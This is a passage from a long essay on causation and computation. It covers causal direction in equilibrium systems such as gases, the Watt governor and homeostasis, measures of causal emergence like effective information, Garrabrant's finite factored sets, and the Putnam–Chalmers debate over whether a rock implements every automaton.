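Kalinin acknowledges that causal constraints models are the closest existing idea, and sees the advance as turning a constraint into a directed equation. That is useful, but naming a variable as the target does not ensure that the equipment behaves as the equation predicts. Suppose someone heats a gas under a free piston and names P as the target, with V unchanged. The equation would give a higher pressure, but the piston would actually rise, increasing V. The compatibility condition excludes this mistake only if the rest of the model already describes the piston.

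Kalinin suggests a way to tell a causal zero from an ordinary mechanism. In a gas at constant temperature, setting the volume changes the pressure and setting the pressure changes the volume, whereas the gates of the logic circuit work in only one direction. Experiments can therefore show that a system has no fixed causal direction, even if the direction in each experiment depends on the set-up.

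### Bathtubs, engines and bodies

The difference between a settled system and a changing one also matters for systems with a purpose. Weinberger begins with a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Suppose the tap supplies 10 litres a minute and the water has settled at a constant depth. Widening the drain at first lets out more than 10 litres a minute, but as the water gets shallower, the pressure at the drain falls and the outflow drops back to 10. The size of the drain therefore affects the outflow a minute later, but after an hour it affects only the depth. Dash found four correct settled causal graphs for a bathtub, depending on the timescale, and recovered each from simulated data by varying the time step.

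The Watt governor uses this kind of feedback to regulate a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards on their arms and partly close the steam valve. The engine's acceleration is proportional to the turning force from the steam minus the opposing force from the load. When the speed settles, the two forces are equal. In the settled graph, the load therefore determines the steam force, which determines the angle of the arms and the speed.

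Weinberger points out that the governor could not work if it kept the engine's speed constant, as textbooks often say it does. The arms admit more steam only by dropping, and they drop only if the engine slows, so a heavier load leaves the engine running slightly slower. People can control the steam supply by changing the load, but only as long as nobody fixes the speed. If a second motor held the speed fixed, the arms would not move and the steam supply would no longer follow the load.

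Unlike the governor, cruise control in a car adds up past departures from the chosen speed, so it can return the car to exactly that speed. A hill may slow the car briefly, but it does not change the speed at which the car settles. Both devices use feedback, but an arrow from load to settled speed belongs only in the governor's graph.

*Homeostasis* is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood pressure within a range. Weinberger argues that these quantities, like the speed of the engine, have to vary for the body to meet changing demands. Blood pressure, for example, differs between sleep and exercise. If long-term stress has raised it, a treatment aimed only at lowering it may fail because the body compensates in other ways. To predict the result, a doctor needs to know what the body will adjust when the treatment holds blood pressure down, and a graph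 of the body's normal settled state may not show this.

### Following the changes through time

Pearl has argued that balances such as supply and demand need no special kind of causal relation, because a more detailed model will contain directed equations from which the balance follows. Kalinin accepts this and finds the extra detail in differential equations. For the gas, Kalinin uses

dP/dt = α(nRT/V − P),

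where α sets the speed of the change. If someone suddenly halves the volume and the temperature stays at 300 K, the pressure rises from 100 kPa towards 200 kPa and reaches about 163 kPa after a time of 1/α. V and T affect P, and the gas law describes the state in which P has stopped changing.

But the equation dV/dt = β(nRT/P − V), where β sets the speed, leads to the same law with the arrow between V and P reversed. Kalinin concedes that the pressure equation is a simplified description, not derived from the dynamics of molecules. The pressure equation suits a pinned piston and the volume equation suits a free one, so the arrow's direction still depends on the set-up when time is used this way.

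Dash's dynamic model of the piston does better because volume and temperature affect pressure, and pressure pushes the piston, with or without the pin. Inserting the pin only sets the piston's velocity and acceleration to zero, and the same model yields both equilibrium graphs. The enzyme's rate equations also give the right result for every intervention in the table, because they start from the actual amounts. Beretta treats structural causal models as compressed descriptions of processes over time, and shows how to derive them from a class of linear models if the process is stable.

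A settled gas contains no record of the process that produced it. One mole at 200 kPa and 300 K may have been compressed in a water bath, or compressed in an insulated cylinder and then cooled. In both cases it will respond identically to the next intervention, provided the walls, piston and surroundings are now the same. Its causal structure therefore depends on its present set-up, not its history. The enzyme reaction doesn't need a separate record of the past either. Its settled state depends on the starting total, but that total is still present as free and bound enzyme.

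So a model that follows how the gas changes over time can restore causal arrows that the gas law lacks, but only down to a certain timescale. Dash's model uses the gas law to calculate pressure from volume at every moment, which assumes that the gas evens out much faster than the piston moves. Sound takes up to about a millisecond to cross a cylinder of this size. During that time after a sudden push, the gas is denser near the piston than at the far end, so it has no single pressure for the volume to affect.

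## Which variables count: molecules, averages or other descriptions

Every definition of cause so far has assumed that someone has already chosen the variables, but a gas, unlike the logic circuit, doesn't come divided into variables. For about a millisecond after a sudden push, the gas in a cylinder has no single pressure, but its molecules still have positions and velocities. So perhaps causal claims about gases are really about molecules, and pressure is only a convenient description.

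Any way of sorting a system's possible states into groups defines a variable, whose value is the group that contains the system's current state. There are 15 ways to sort four states and 4,140 ways to sort eight. Pressure corresponds to one way of sorting the microstates of a gas. The sum of the speeds of every thousandth molecule, which nobody uses, corresponds to another.

### What collisions leave intact

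Collisions explain much of the difference. In a row of billiard balls of radius R, spaced a distance L apart, a player aims the first ball along the row but is off by a small angle Δθ. The ball arrives about LΔθ off centre, so the second ball sets off at an angle of about (L/2R)Δθ. Each later collision multiplies the error by L/2R. With balls 6 cm across and 60 cm apart, this factor is 10, so an error of a millionth of a radian grows to a tenth of a radian, about 6 degrees, after five collisions. A molecule in air travels more than a hundred times its own diameter between collisions and has several billion collisions a second.

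This rapid growth of small errors is called chaos. In principle it destroys no information, since the laws are reversible. But a longer forecast requires knowing the starting positions to more decimal places, and nobody can measure enough of them. Knowing roughly where the molecules are now soon becomes useless for predicting where they will be.

Energy is different because collisions conserve it. Someone who knows the energy of an isolated gas to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% tomorrow. The same goes for the number of molecules and, if the walls are rigid, the volume. Once the gas has settled, these three quantities determine its pressure and temperature. This makes pressure and temperature useful for long-range predictions, unlike the speed of every thousandth molecule.

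However, conservation picks out information, not a particular set of variables. The product and ratio of pressure and volume, for example, carry the same information as pressure and volume themselves. Causal arrows run between variables, so chaos doesn't determine the arrows. Some useful variables also don't depend on conservation laws. No law of physics conserves the sequence of an animal's genes, but its cells copy the sequence accurately enough for it to matter decades later.

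### The argument that only molecules do any work

The pressure of a gas cannot change unless something about its molecules changes. Philosophers express this by saying that pressure *supervenes* on the molecules. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim for the view that higher levels make no causal contribution of their own. The best-known argument for this view is the causal exclusion argument. Applied to a gas that lifts a piston, it runs:

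1. The state of the molecules fixes the pressure.
2. The molecules, together with the piston and the laws of motion, are enough to make the piston rise.
3. The rise does not have two separate and complete causes.
4. So the pressure contributes nothing.

One view is that people use macroscopic descriptions only because they cannot calculate with 10²³ molecules. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the "null hypothesis" of reductionism.

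The weak point is the third step, because the pressure is not *separate* from the molecules. The argument assumes that only one of them can be the cause. If a cause is anything that would make a difference when manipulated, raising the pressure and speeding up the molecules can both make the piston rise, and speeding up the molecules is often how one raises the pressure. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and he sees no conflict between this and the fact that his nose consists of particles that obey the laws of physics.

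### Measuring causal power in bits

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, went further. They argued that a coarse description can have *more* causal power than the detailed description that fixes it, and called this *causal emergence*. Their measure is *effective information*, or EI. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its n states equally often and asks how much the choice reveals about the next state. The formula in Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, amounts to

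EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Eᵢ ‖ Ē).

Here Eᵢ is the set of probabilities for the next state after someone sets the system to state i, and Ē is the average of Eᵢ over all n states. D measures, in bits, how much Eᵢ differs from Ē. It is the average of log₂(Eᵢ/Ē) over the possible next states, weighted by Eᵢ. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

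Consider a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

1. On average, each state comes next with probability 1/4. The first three share 3/4 equally, and the fourth has the remaining 1/4.
2. After someone sets one of the first three states, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each. Each of these settings contributes log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), or about 0.415 bits.
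3. After someone sets the fourth state, the outcome is certain. This contributes log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

We can now merge the first three states into a group. To set the system to this group, we pick one of its members at random. The group and the fourth state each always lead back to themselves, so the EI is exactly 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than with the four separate states.

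The gain is possible because EI equals log₂ n multiplied by *effectiveness*, a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably different states lead to different outcomes. Merging halves log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises effectiveness from about 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares this with sending messages over a noisy line. If the receiver can't tell three of the signals apart, using them as separate signals only creates errors. EI can also rise without noise. A network of six AND gates is entirely predictable, but many of its states lead to the same next state, and grouping the gates raises EI from 2.43 bits to 3.

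### Who chooses the interventions

Aaronson traces the gain to a change in the interventions. Choosing among the four states with equal probability picks one of the first three 75% of the time, while choosing between the group and the fourth state with equal probability does so 50% of the time. The table applies each set of interventions to both descriptions.

| Probability of setting each state | Four separate states | First three merged |
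|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for every state | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 for each of the first three, 1/2 for the fourth | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the same interventions, merging states can never add information in this sense, because the exact state already determines which group it belongs to. Causal emergence appears only if one compares 0.81 bits from one set of interventions with 1 bit from the other.

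Hoel replies in *A primer on causal emergence* that using the same interventions at both scales would bring in irrelevant detail. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, one would have to count the atomic arrangements that correspond to "up" and "down" and weight the two positions by those counts. Researchers don't weight the treatments in a randomised trial this way.

That is a good reason to test a switch by putting it in the up and down positions equally often, but it doesn't show that the switch has more causal power than its atoms. Someone who controlled the atoms and arranged them so that the switch was up half the time would learn at least as much about the bulb. Hoel also suggested in 2016 that nature may intervene on some systems in a regular pattern that suits a coarse description. If so, whether a system shows causal emergence would depend partly on its surroundings.

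Equal weighting also causes trouble inside a group. "Total cholesterol" combines two kinds of particle that have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind goes up. Merging such variables can still raise EI. Suppose a system in state 1 moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, while from state 2 it moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. State 3 always leads to itself. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the EI from 0.73 to 0.76 bits. The merged model gives a 10% probability of moving to state 3, but this is an average of 0% from state 1 and 20% from state 2. Work on causal abstraction sets a stricter test, under which interventions on the detailed and simplified models must give matching results.

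### Causal emergence without the size of the system

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, looked at more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and statistics. They found that all of them build on two quantities or close relatives of them:

- The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), the probability that e follows c.
- The *necessity* of c for e is 1 minus the probability that e would occur if something other than c had happened.

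All the measures showed causal emergence in some systems. Hoel introduced his revised theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and published it as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). The theory scores a description by adding the average sufficiency to the average necessity and subtracting 1.

In the four-state system, sufficiency is 1/3 for each move among the first three states and 1 for state 4, so the average is 1/2. For necessity, take a move from state 1 to state 2. The system would also go to state 2 a third of the time from state 2 or 3, and never from state 4. Averaged over these three states, the probability of reaching state 2 is 2/9, so the necessity of state 1 is 7/9. State 4 can be reached only from itself, so its necessity is 1, and the average necessity is 5/6. The score is 1/2 + 5/6 − 1, or 1/3. After merging, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, so the score is 1.

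Aaronson's objection does not remove this gain. If someone sets the fourth state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the separate states score 0.6 and the merged description still scores 1.

Unlike EI, the new score leaves out log₂ n. Hoel supports the change with a system of eight states in two groups of four, which moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Merging each group into a single state leaves EI at 1 bit but raises the new score from about 0.14 to 1. Hoel concludes that EI misses some causal emergence. But Aaronson's diagnosis also predicts that EI will stay the same, because the groups are equal in size and choosing equally between them is the same as choosing equally among the eight states.

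A drawback of dropping log₂ n is that the score no longer accounts for how many states a system has. In 2016 Hoel defended including log₂ n with the example of a dial that has 256 positions and controls a lamp with 256 levels of brightness. The dial has an EI of 8 bits and an ordinary switch has 1 bit, although both are fully sufficient and necessary for their effects. Under the new score, both get 1. A description can therefore score higher while predicting less. In the four-state system, the merged description is certain because it no longer predicts which of the first three states comes next. But merging states doesn't always raise the score. Four states that follow one another completely at random score 0, and still score 0 after merging in pairs.

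The revised theory also covers a series of scales, whereas the original picked out one best scale. It merges states step by step, discards groupings that don't fit the detailed behaviour, and records the gain at each step. Hoel's *emergent complexity* measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps. It was 1.67 bits for a system that gained mostly at the last step and 2.56 bits for a similar system in which intermediate groupings contributed more.

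Hoel concedes that causal emergence vanishes if every state has one certain successor and no two states share a successor. Newton's laws give a closed gas this property. Each state of the molecules is therefore fully sufficient and necessary for the next, and no average can improve on that. Hoel answers that few scientific models are like this, since most leave something out, and repeats Pearl's point that causation disappears from a model of the whole universe. This is a fair defence of using the theory in fields such as neuroscience, where nobody has a complete description. It is a weaker answer to the exclusion argument, which concerns the complete physical state.

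### A separate law for goals

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, accept much of the exclusion argument and reject measures such as EI as a way round it. They want to explain how an agent's beliefs and desires could affect its neurons. Let x be the detailed physical state of the agent, v the rest of the physical world, and X = b(x) a higher-level feature that supervenes on x. Suppose the law for x even mentions X:

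next (x, v) = p(x, v, X).

Substituting b(x) for X gives p(x, v, b(x)), which depends only on x and v. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an *epiphenomenon*, something that accompanies the physical process without affecting it. They add that nobody can intervene on X without changing x, so an interventionist test doesn't help.

Their solution adds a list of instructions for combining several higher-level features into an equation. For example, suppose one network in a brain doubles a number and another adds 3. The list might require both orders to give the same result. Starting from 1, adding first gives 8 and doubling first gives 5, so the error is 3. Feedback then adjusts the connections in the networks until the error disappears, perhaps by changing "add 3" to "add 0". If the list specified a different equation, the error would be different and feedback would change the networks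 in a different way.

The list changes by its own law, separate from the law for x. One can alter the list without directly altering the networks, which are affected later through the feedback. Ohmura and colleagues call this *supervenient causation* and identify the law for the list with the agent's "I".

The model is a reasonable description of a controller that can change its own goals. But on the paper's account, the list does not supervene on x. If a brain or computer stores the list, the list is part of the complete physical state, and a single law for that larger state would cover everything. The same substitution would then remove X again. So the model shows how one stored part of a system can redirect another part, but not how an average such as pressure could affect the molecules it describes.

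### Finding an order in time without given variables

The choice can also be between equally detailed descriptions, not just between coarser and finer ones. Scott Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data start with a list of variables, and that their conclusions depend heavily on that list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason well from the wrong variables. Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possible outcomes and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable.

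Suppose an observer records the side the mouse chooses as X and the side it lands on as Y, with 0 for right and 1 for left. X XOR Y is 1 when X and Y differ, which here means that the mouse slipped.

| Choice (X) | Landing (Y) | Slipped (X XOR Y) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% |

The mouse slips 10% of the time whichever side it chooses, so X is independent of X XOR Y. But X is not independent of Y, since the mouse lands on the left 90% of the time if it chooses left and 10% of the time if it chooses right.

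Any two of choice, landing and slipping are enough to identify the outcome. Garrabrant calls a set of variables a *factorisation* if every combination of their values matches exactly one outcome, and calls its members *factors*. Choice and landing form one factorisation of the four outcomes, and choice and slipping form another. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorisations.

Given a factorisation, the *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X comes *before* Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one other factor. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, compares a history to the region of space and time from which light could have reached an event. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factors in common. Garrabrant proves that they are orthogonal exactly when they are independent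 under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another.

The order of choice and landing then follows, without assuming which variables are the factors:

1. Choice is independent of slipping. Assume that this is because their histories share no factors.
2. Landing and slipping together determine choice. Every factor in the history of choice must therefore be in the history of landing or of slipping. None is in the history of slipping, so all are in the history of landing.
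3. Choice and landing together determine slipping. By the same reasoning, the whole history of slipping is in the history of landing.
4. Slipping varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of landing but not in the history of choice. Choice therefore comes before landing.

Pearl's method could not have found this from X and Y alone, because an arrow in either direction fits two correlated variables. Adding X XOR Y as a third variable doesn't help, because his method has trouble with variables that determine one another.

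The argument is most likely to go wrong at the first step. If the mouse chose each side half the time, landing would also be independent of slipping, and the same argument would put landing before choice. At least one of the independences would have to be a coincidence, and we couldn't tell which from the data. Such coincidences require exactly balanced probabilities, but fair coins and symmetrical equipment are common. The method also needs the chance of slipping to be the same on both sides. If the ice were thicker on the left, choice would no longer be independent of slipping, and the argument wouldn't apply. Garrabrant's main results require a finite set of outcomes, so they don't cover a gas with continuously varying positions.

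The causal order of variables also doesn't always match their order in time. The microstate of a gas determines its pressure, so the history of the pressure is contained in the history of the microstate. The pressure can therefore count as coming before the microstate, even when both describe the gas at the same moment.

### Where purposes enter

In the mouse example, the data favour choice and slipping as the basic variables and landing as their result, and this inference doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But someone chose to record the two sides rather than the mouse's heart rate or the temperature of the ice, so the outcomes given to the method were already a coarse description of the mouse.

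In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) discusses with the researcher John Wentworth whether useful abstractions depend on a person's goals, using pressure as an example. Choosing only conserved quantities doesn't remove this dependence. Collisions conserve the amounts of oxygen and nitrogen in a tank as well as the total number of molecules, but an engineer who wants to know whether the tank will burst can ignore the mixture, while a diver who has to breathe the gas needs to know it. Someone who wants to know when a sound will reach the far end of the tank needs variables that chaos will soon make useless.

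So all of these methods select variables partly by reference to someone's purposes. A purpose determines which differences matter, over what time and with how much precision, but not which variables predict them. The tank would burst at the same pressure even if the engineer decided to track the speed of every thousandth molecule.

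## Whether causal structure decides what a rock computes

Anyone free to group a system's states in any way can describe even a rock as a computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this to argue against *functionalism*, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, for example by running the right program. If every rock runs every program, then either rocks have minds or running the right program is not enough to have one.

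Putnam published the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers reconstructs it and replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for which state follows which. On the simplest account of *implementation*, a physical system implements an automaton if its physical states can be matched to the automaton's states so that they follow one another as the rules require.

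Putnam's automaton has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He argues that a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same microstate twice, because changing light and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it.
2. Let s₁ be the set of microstates that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets do not overlap.
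3. Let the physical state a be "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and let b be "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. Minute by minute, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. Matching a with A and b with B gives the sequence that the automaton requires.

The method works for any automaton without inputs. For one that cycles through three states, the first group would be s₁, s₄ and s₇, the second s₂ and s₅, and the third s₃ and s₆.

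Chalmers does not rest his argument on how contrived these groups look, because he doubts that an objective line between natural and unnatural groups could rule them out. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that ordinary physical states, such as a rock's electric charge, also combine unconnected sets of microstates.

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. The rule "A leads to B" means that the system would go into B however it came to be in A. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered microstates outside all seven sets. Putnam's argument that the rock's state determines what it does next also relied on the conditions around the rock during the following minutes. Chalmers considers this illegitimate because fixing everything that will act on the rock leaves nothing that could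 go differently.

The second failure concerns states the rock never visits. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to A. Putnam's construction assigns no physical state to C, so nothing makes it true that the rock would go from C to D.

### Repairing the argument with a clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own objections can be met if the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position it is in. He thinks most physical systems contain both, and Sprevak remarks that a wristwatch placed inside the system would supply them.

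The table applies the construction to the automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. To fill in a row, one chooses a starting state and follows the rules.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The table includes the second row because the first never reaches C or D. A now corresponds to three combinations in the table: clock at 1 with dial at 1, and clock at 3 with the dial in either position. From each of these, the clock moves on and the system enters a combination labelled B. So if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go into B. The other three rules hold in the same way, provided the clock never runs out of new states.

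A cylinder of gas with a watch in it would therefore implement every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. From any starting state, they follow a single path that ends in a loop, so a clock and a dial can match everything they do.

### Adding inputs

When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on which input arrives, so its paths branch. A clock alone can't implement such an automaton, because it moves to the same next state whatever the input. Chalmers again solves this by adding an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder would.

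Suppose an automaton has two states, Even and Odd. An input of 1 switches its state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Now suppose a recorder stores the same inputs, and we label each possible recording Even or Odd by the number of 1s in it, so "10" is Odd and "101" is Even. If a 1 arrives when the recording is labelled Odd, the longer recording will be labelled Even. The labels would also match the automaton's states for inputs that never arrive, so the recorder passes the counterfactual test. But the counting was done by whoever assigned the labels, since the recorder only stored the inputs.

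The system must also produce the right outputs, which excludes most rocks. But any system that gives the right output for every input will implement *every* automaton with that behaviour once it has a dial and an input recorder. Chalmers imagines one device that always outputs 0 and another that works out whether its input is a prime number, then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and recorder attached, the first device implements the second's automaton. Two people who behaved alike would implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera. Functionalism would then come close to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways.

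### Machines whose states have parts

Chalmers's remedy is the *combinatorial state automaton* (CSA). Its state is a list of values, one for each component, and a separate rule determines each component's next value. In a physical system that implements a CSA, each component corresponds to a distinct region, and the rules hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

The logic circuit can serve as an example if all its gates update at the same moment. It has seven components, including the four inputs, and therefore 2⁷ = 128 possible states. C's next value is 1 if B1 and B2 agree and 0 if they differ, so the region for C has to respond to the regions for B1 and B2.

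Putting a clock, a dial and an input memory in every region does not achieve this. Suppose someone changes only the region for B2. The recording in the region for C stays the same, so that region goes into the same next state as before, even though the rule now requires a different value. The earlier trick worked because each label applied to the whole system and could depend on all of it, whereas a label for C can depend only on what is in C's own region.

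One way round this is for each region to copy the contents of all the regions at every step, so that its own contents reveal the entire previous state. But with three components, the recordings would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers estimates that a system built this way to match a brain would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He thinks such a system should not count as an implementation even if it could be built, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

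Without the requirement of distinct regions, the trick would work again. "B2 is 1" could then mean that the whole system is in a state labelled with a combination in which B2 is 1. Anything that implements an ordinary automaton with 128 states and the corresponding transitions would count as implementing the circuit. An intervention on B2 has to change B2 while leaving B1 alone, which separate regions make possible.

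The requirement may also be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a stored value can move, so no single region corresponds to it. Chalmers suggests describing such a machine as a CSA whose components are fixed locations, then relating that CSA mathematically to the one with movable values. Sprevak also worries that translating other kinds of machine into CSAs loses part of how they work. A Turing machine, for instance, has a tape that holds data and a head that controls what happens to the data, but a CSA treats both as entries in one list.

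### Branches that are never taken

Chalmers's definition depends on what a system would do in situations that never arise. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked whether such facts could matter to conscious experience. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an inactive part of a system. The system can no longer respond as it would have in some other situation, but it seems odd that this should change what it experiences now.

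Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, develops a similar argument with two robots. The first is looking at a red square and runs a program that, by assumption, gives it experiences. The second has no branches but goes through the same sequence of states under Putnam's mapping. Since the input is always the red square, the first robot uses only one path through its program. Bishop imagines deleting the unused branches one at a time until the first robot becomes the second. If only the first had experiences, the experience of red would have to change or disappear at some deletion, even though the deleted states had played no part in what the robot did. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that if the first robot has experiences, so does any open physical system.

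Bishop's argument is about experience, and does not show that counterfactuals are irrelevant to computation. A device that answers "5" to 2 + 3, but would also have answered "5" to every other sum, is not an adder. Similarly, deleting branches from the robot's program changes what it computes, even if it doesn't change what the robot feels. Someone could therefore agree with Bishop that the deletion doesn't affect experience and still keep Chalmers's definition of computation, but would have to give up the idea that running the right program is enough for experience.

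In discussion, Chalmers replied that only the first robot is sensitive to its input. Bishop responded by imagining a fault between the first robot's camera and its image store, so that the store always contains a red square. The robot is now insensitive to its surroundings, but its program runs as before, and presumably its experience is unchanged. However, the fault leaves every branch of the program in place, so a different image in the store would still produce a different report. This would not be true if the branches were deleted. The example therefore does not show that deleting them would leave experience unchanged, and Bishop's argument still depends on the intuition that unused states cannot affect experience.

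### One device, two computations

A device may implement more than one automaton even when all the required counterfactuals hold. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a gate with three voltage levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high both count as 1 |
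|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate on the first reading and an OR gate on the second. Both readings group adjacent voltages, apply the same threshold to inputs and outputs, and hold for every possible input. A second device is an AND gate on both readings, but when its inputs and output are all at 3 volts, one reading gives 0, 0 → 0 and the other 1, 1 → 1. Shagrir argues that engineers could combine such gates to build a system that ran two complex automata at once, or one automaton in two different states at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, the system might have two minds, one seeing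 a red ball and the other a blue one. Shagrir says he has no proof of this, partly because nobody knows which automata would be enough for a mind.

Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have two minds, much as a computer can run two programs. He would assign each mind to a pair consisting of a system and an automaton. He also holds that which automata a system implements is an objective fact, even when there are several. Shagrir's gate is consistent with this view, since its three-level behaviour determines both two-level readings. But in that case, causal structure does not single out one computation as the one the gate performs.

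Shagrir argues that looking at what the output does may not settle whether a middle voltage counts as 1, because the same ambiguity can recur in the output's effects. For example, a middle voltage might move a robot's arm slightly and a high voltage might move it a lot. The middle voltage could count as 1 because it makes the arm move, but a slight movement may or may not count as moving.

### How free the labels should be

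Under the requirement of distinct regions, people can still group the states within a region as they like, and a small region can contain a great deal of structure. Shagrir cites Christopher Moore, who showed in 1990 that the motion of one particle bouncing between flat and curved mirrors can encode a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. The machine's tape corresponds to the binary digits of the particle's coordinates. Sprevak also argues that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments. Related problems arise when researchers match algorithms to neural networks, and in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of which computations the physical world runs.

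Several philosophers have proposed limits on the labels. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires microstates in the same group to be physically similar. Matthias Scheutz takes the groups from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Shagrir considers Scheutz's approach useful for engineers, who can choose a theory to suit their purposes, but not for functionalists. Functionalists want to explain minds, so they cannot use the fact that brains have minds to justify applying one theory to brains and another to rocks.

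The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam chooses the computation first and then fits the labels to it. In a genuine implementation, one fixes the labels first, and they continue to apply as the system runs. The same objection applies to using a recorder to test for prime numbers. Nobody could label the recordings without already working through the test, so the recorder saves no work.

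Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) require all physical states with the same label to give the same information about the course of the computation. The clock and dial fail this test because a system in A with the dial at 2 must have started from C, which can't be inferred from the label A alone. Applied strictly, the test might also exclude real computer chips, because the exact voltage on a wire can carry traces of earlier signals.

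### A computer made of billiard balls

A gas can compute in a much less contrived way. *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) describes a computer made of identical hard balls and fixed mirrors. The balls obey the same rules as the molecules in the standard model of a perfect gas, and the mirrors correspond to the walls of its container.

The balls move at constant speed over a grid. A ball at a given point at a given moment means 1, and no ball means 0. A logic gate is a place where two balls may meet. If balls arrive from both P and Q, they bounce off each other onto the outer paths, A and D. If only one arrives, it goes straight, along C if it came from P and along B if it came from Q.

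| Path | What a ball on this path means |
|---|---|
| A | Balls came from both P and Q |
| B | A ball came from Q but not from P |
| C | A ball came from P but not from Q |
| D | The same as a ball on path A |

Path A therefore works as the output of an AND gate. If the designer always supplies a ball from P, a ball on path C means "not Q". These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit, and mirrors can turn, delay and cross the paths that connect the gates. Because the laws of motion are reversible, the collision can't lose information as an ordinary AND gate does. Both inputs can be worked out from the four paths together.

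Fredkin and Toffoli remark that any set of moving bodies can count as computing something, if only its own future state. Their billiard-ball computer is special because of how it is arranged. The layout of the mirrors is the hardware, and the starting positions of the balls are the program and its data. If the designer leaves out one ball at the start, the remaining balls produce the correct answer for the changed input, because the mirrors provide a path for each case. In an ordinary gas, removing one molecule soon changes the motion of nearly all the others, but not in a way that follows the rules of any circuit chosen beforehand. The computer's labels are also fixed in advance, as Copeland requires, so someone can read off an answer that nobody has yet worked out.

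But this computer would be extremely sensitive to error. In the earlier row of billiard balls, each collision multiplied an error in aim by ten. At that rate, an error of a billionth of a radian would grow to about 6 degrees after eight collisions. Fredkin and Toffoli ask whether the slightest noise would make the results meaningless, but do not try to answer. By Chalmers's standard, the idealised computer implements its circuit, but a real one would do so only until the errors grew too large for its transitions to be reliable.

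Ordinary computers avoid this by restoring their signals. A gate that receives a slightly weak 1 outputs a full-strength 1, so the error disappears instead of growing. Many different physical states then lead to the same result, which requires the gate to pass energy to its surroundings as heat. When Fredkin and Toffoli wrote, computers gave off between a hundred million and a trillion times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. Restoring signals also makes the labels less arbitrary, since the gate responds in the same way to a range of voltages. But it would not remove every ambiguity, because Shagrir's gate could restore each of its three levels and still be read in two ways.

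### Criteria that go beyond causal structure

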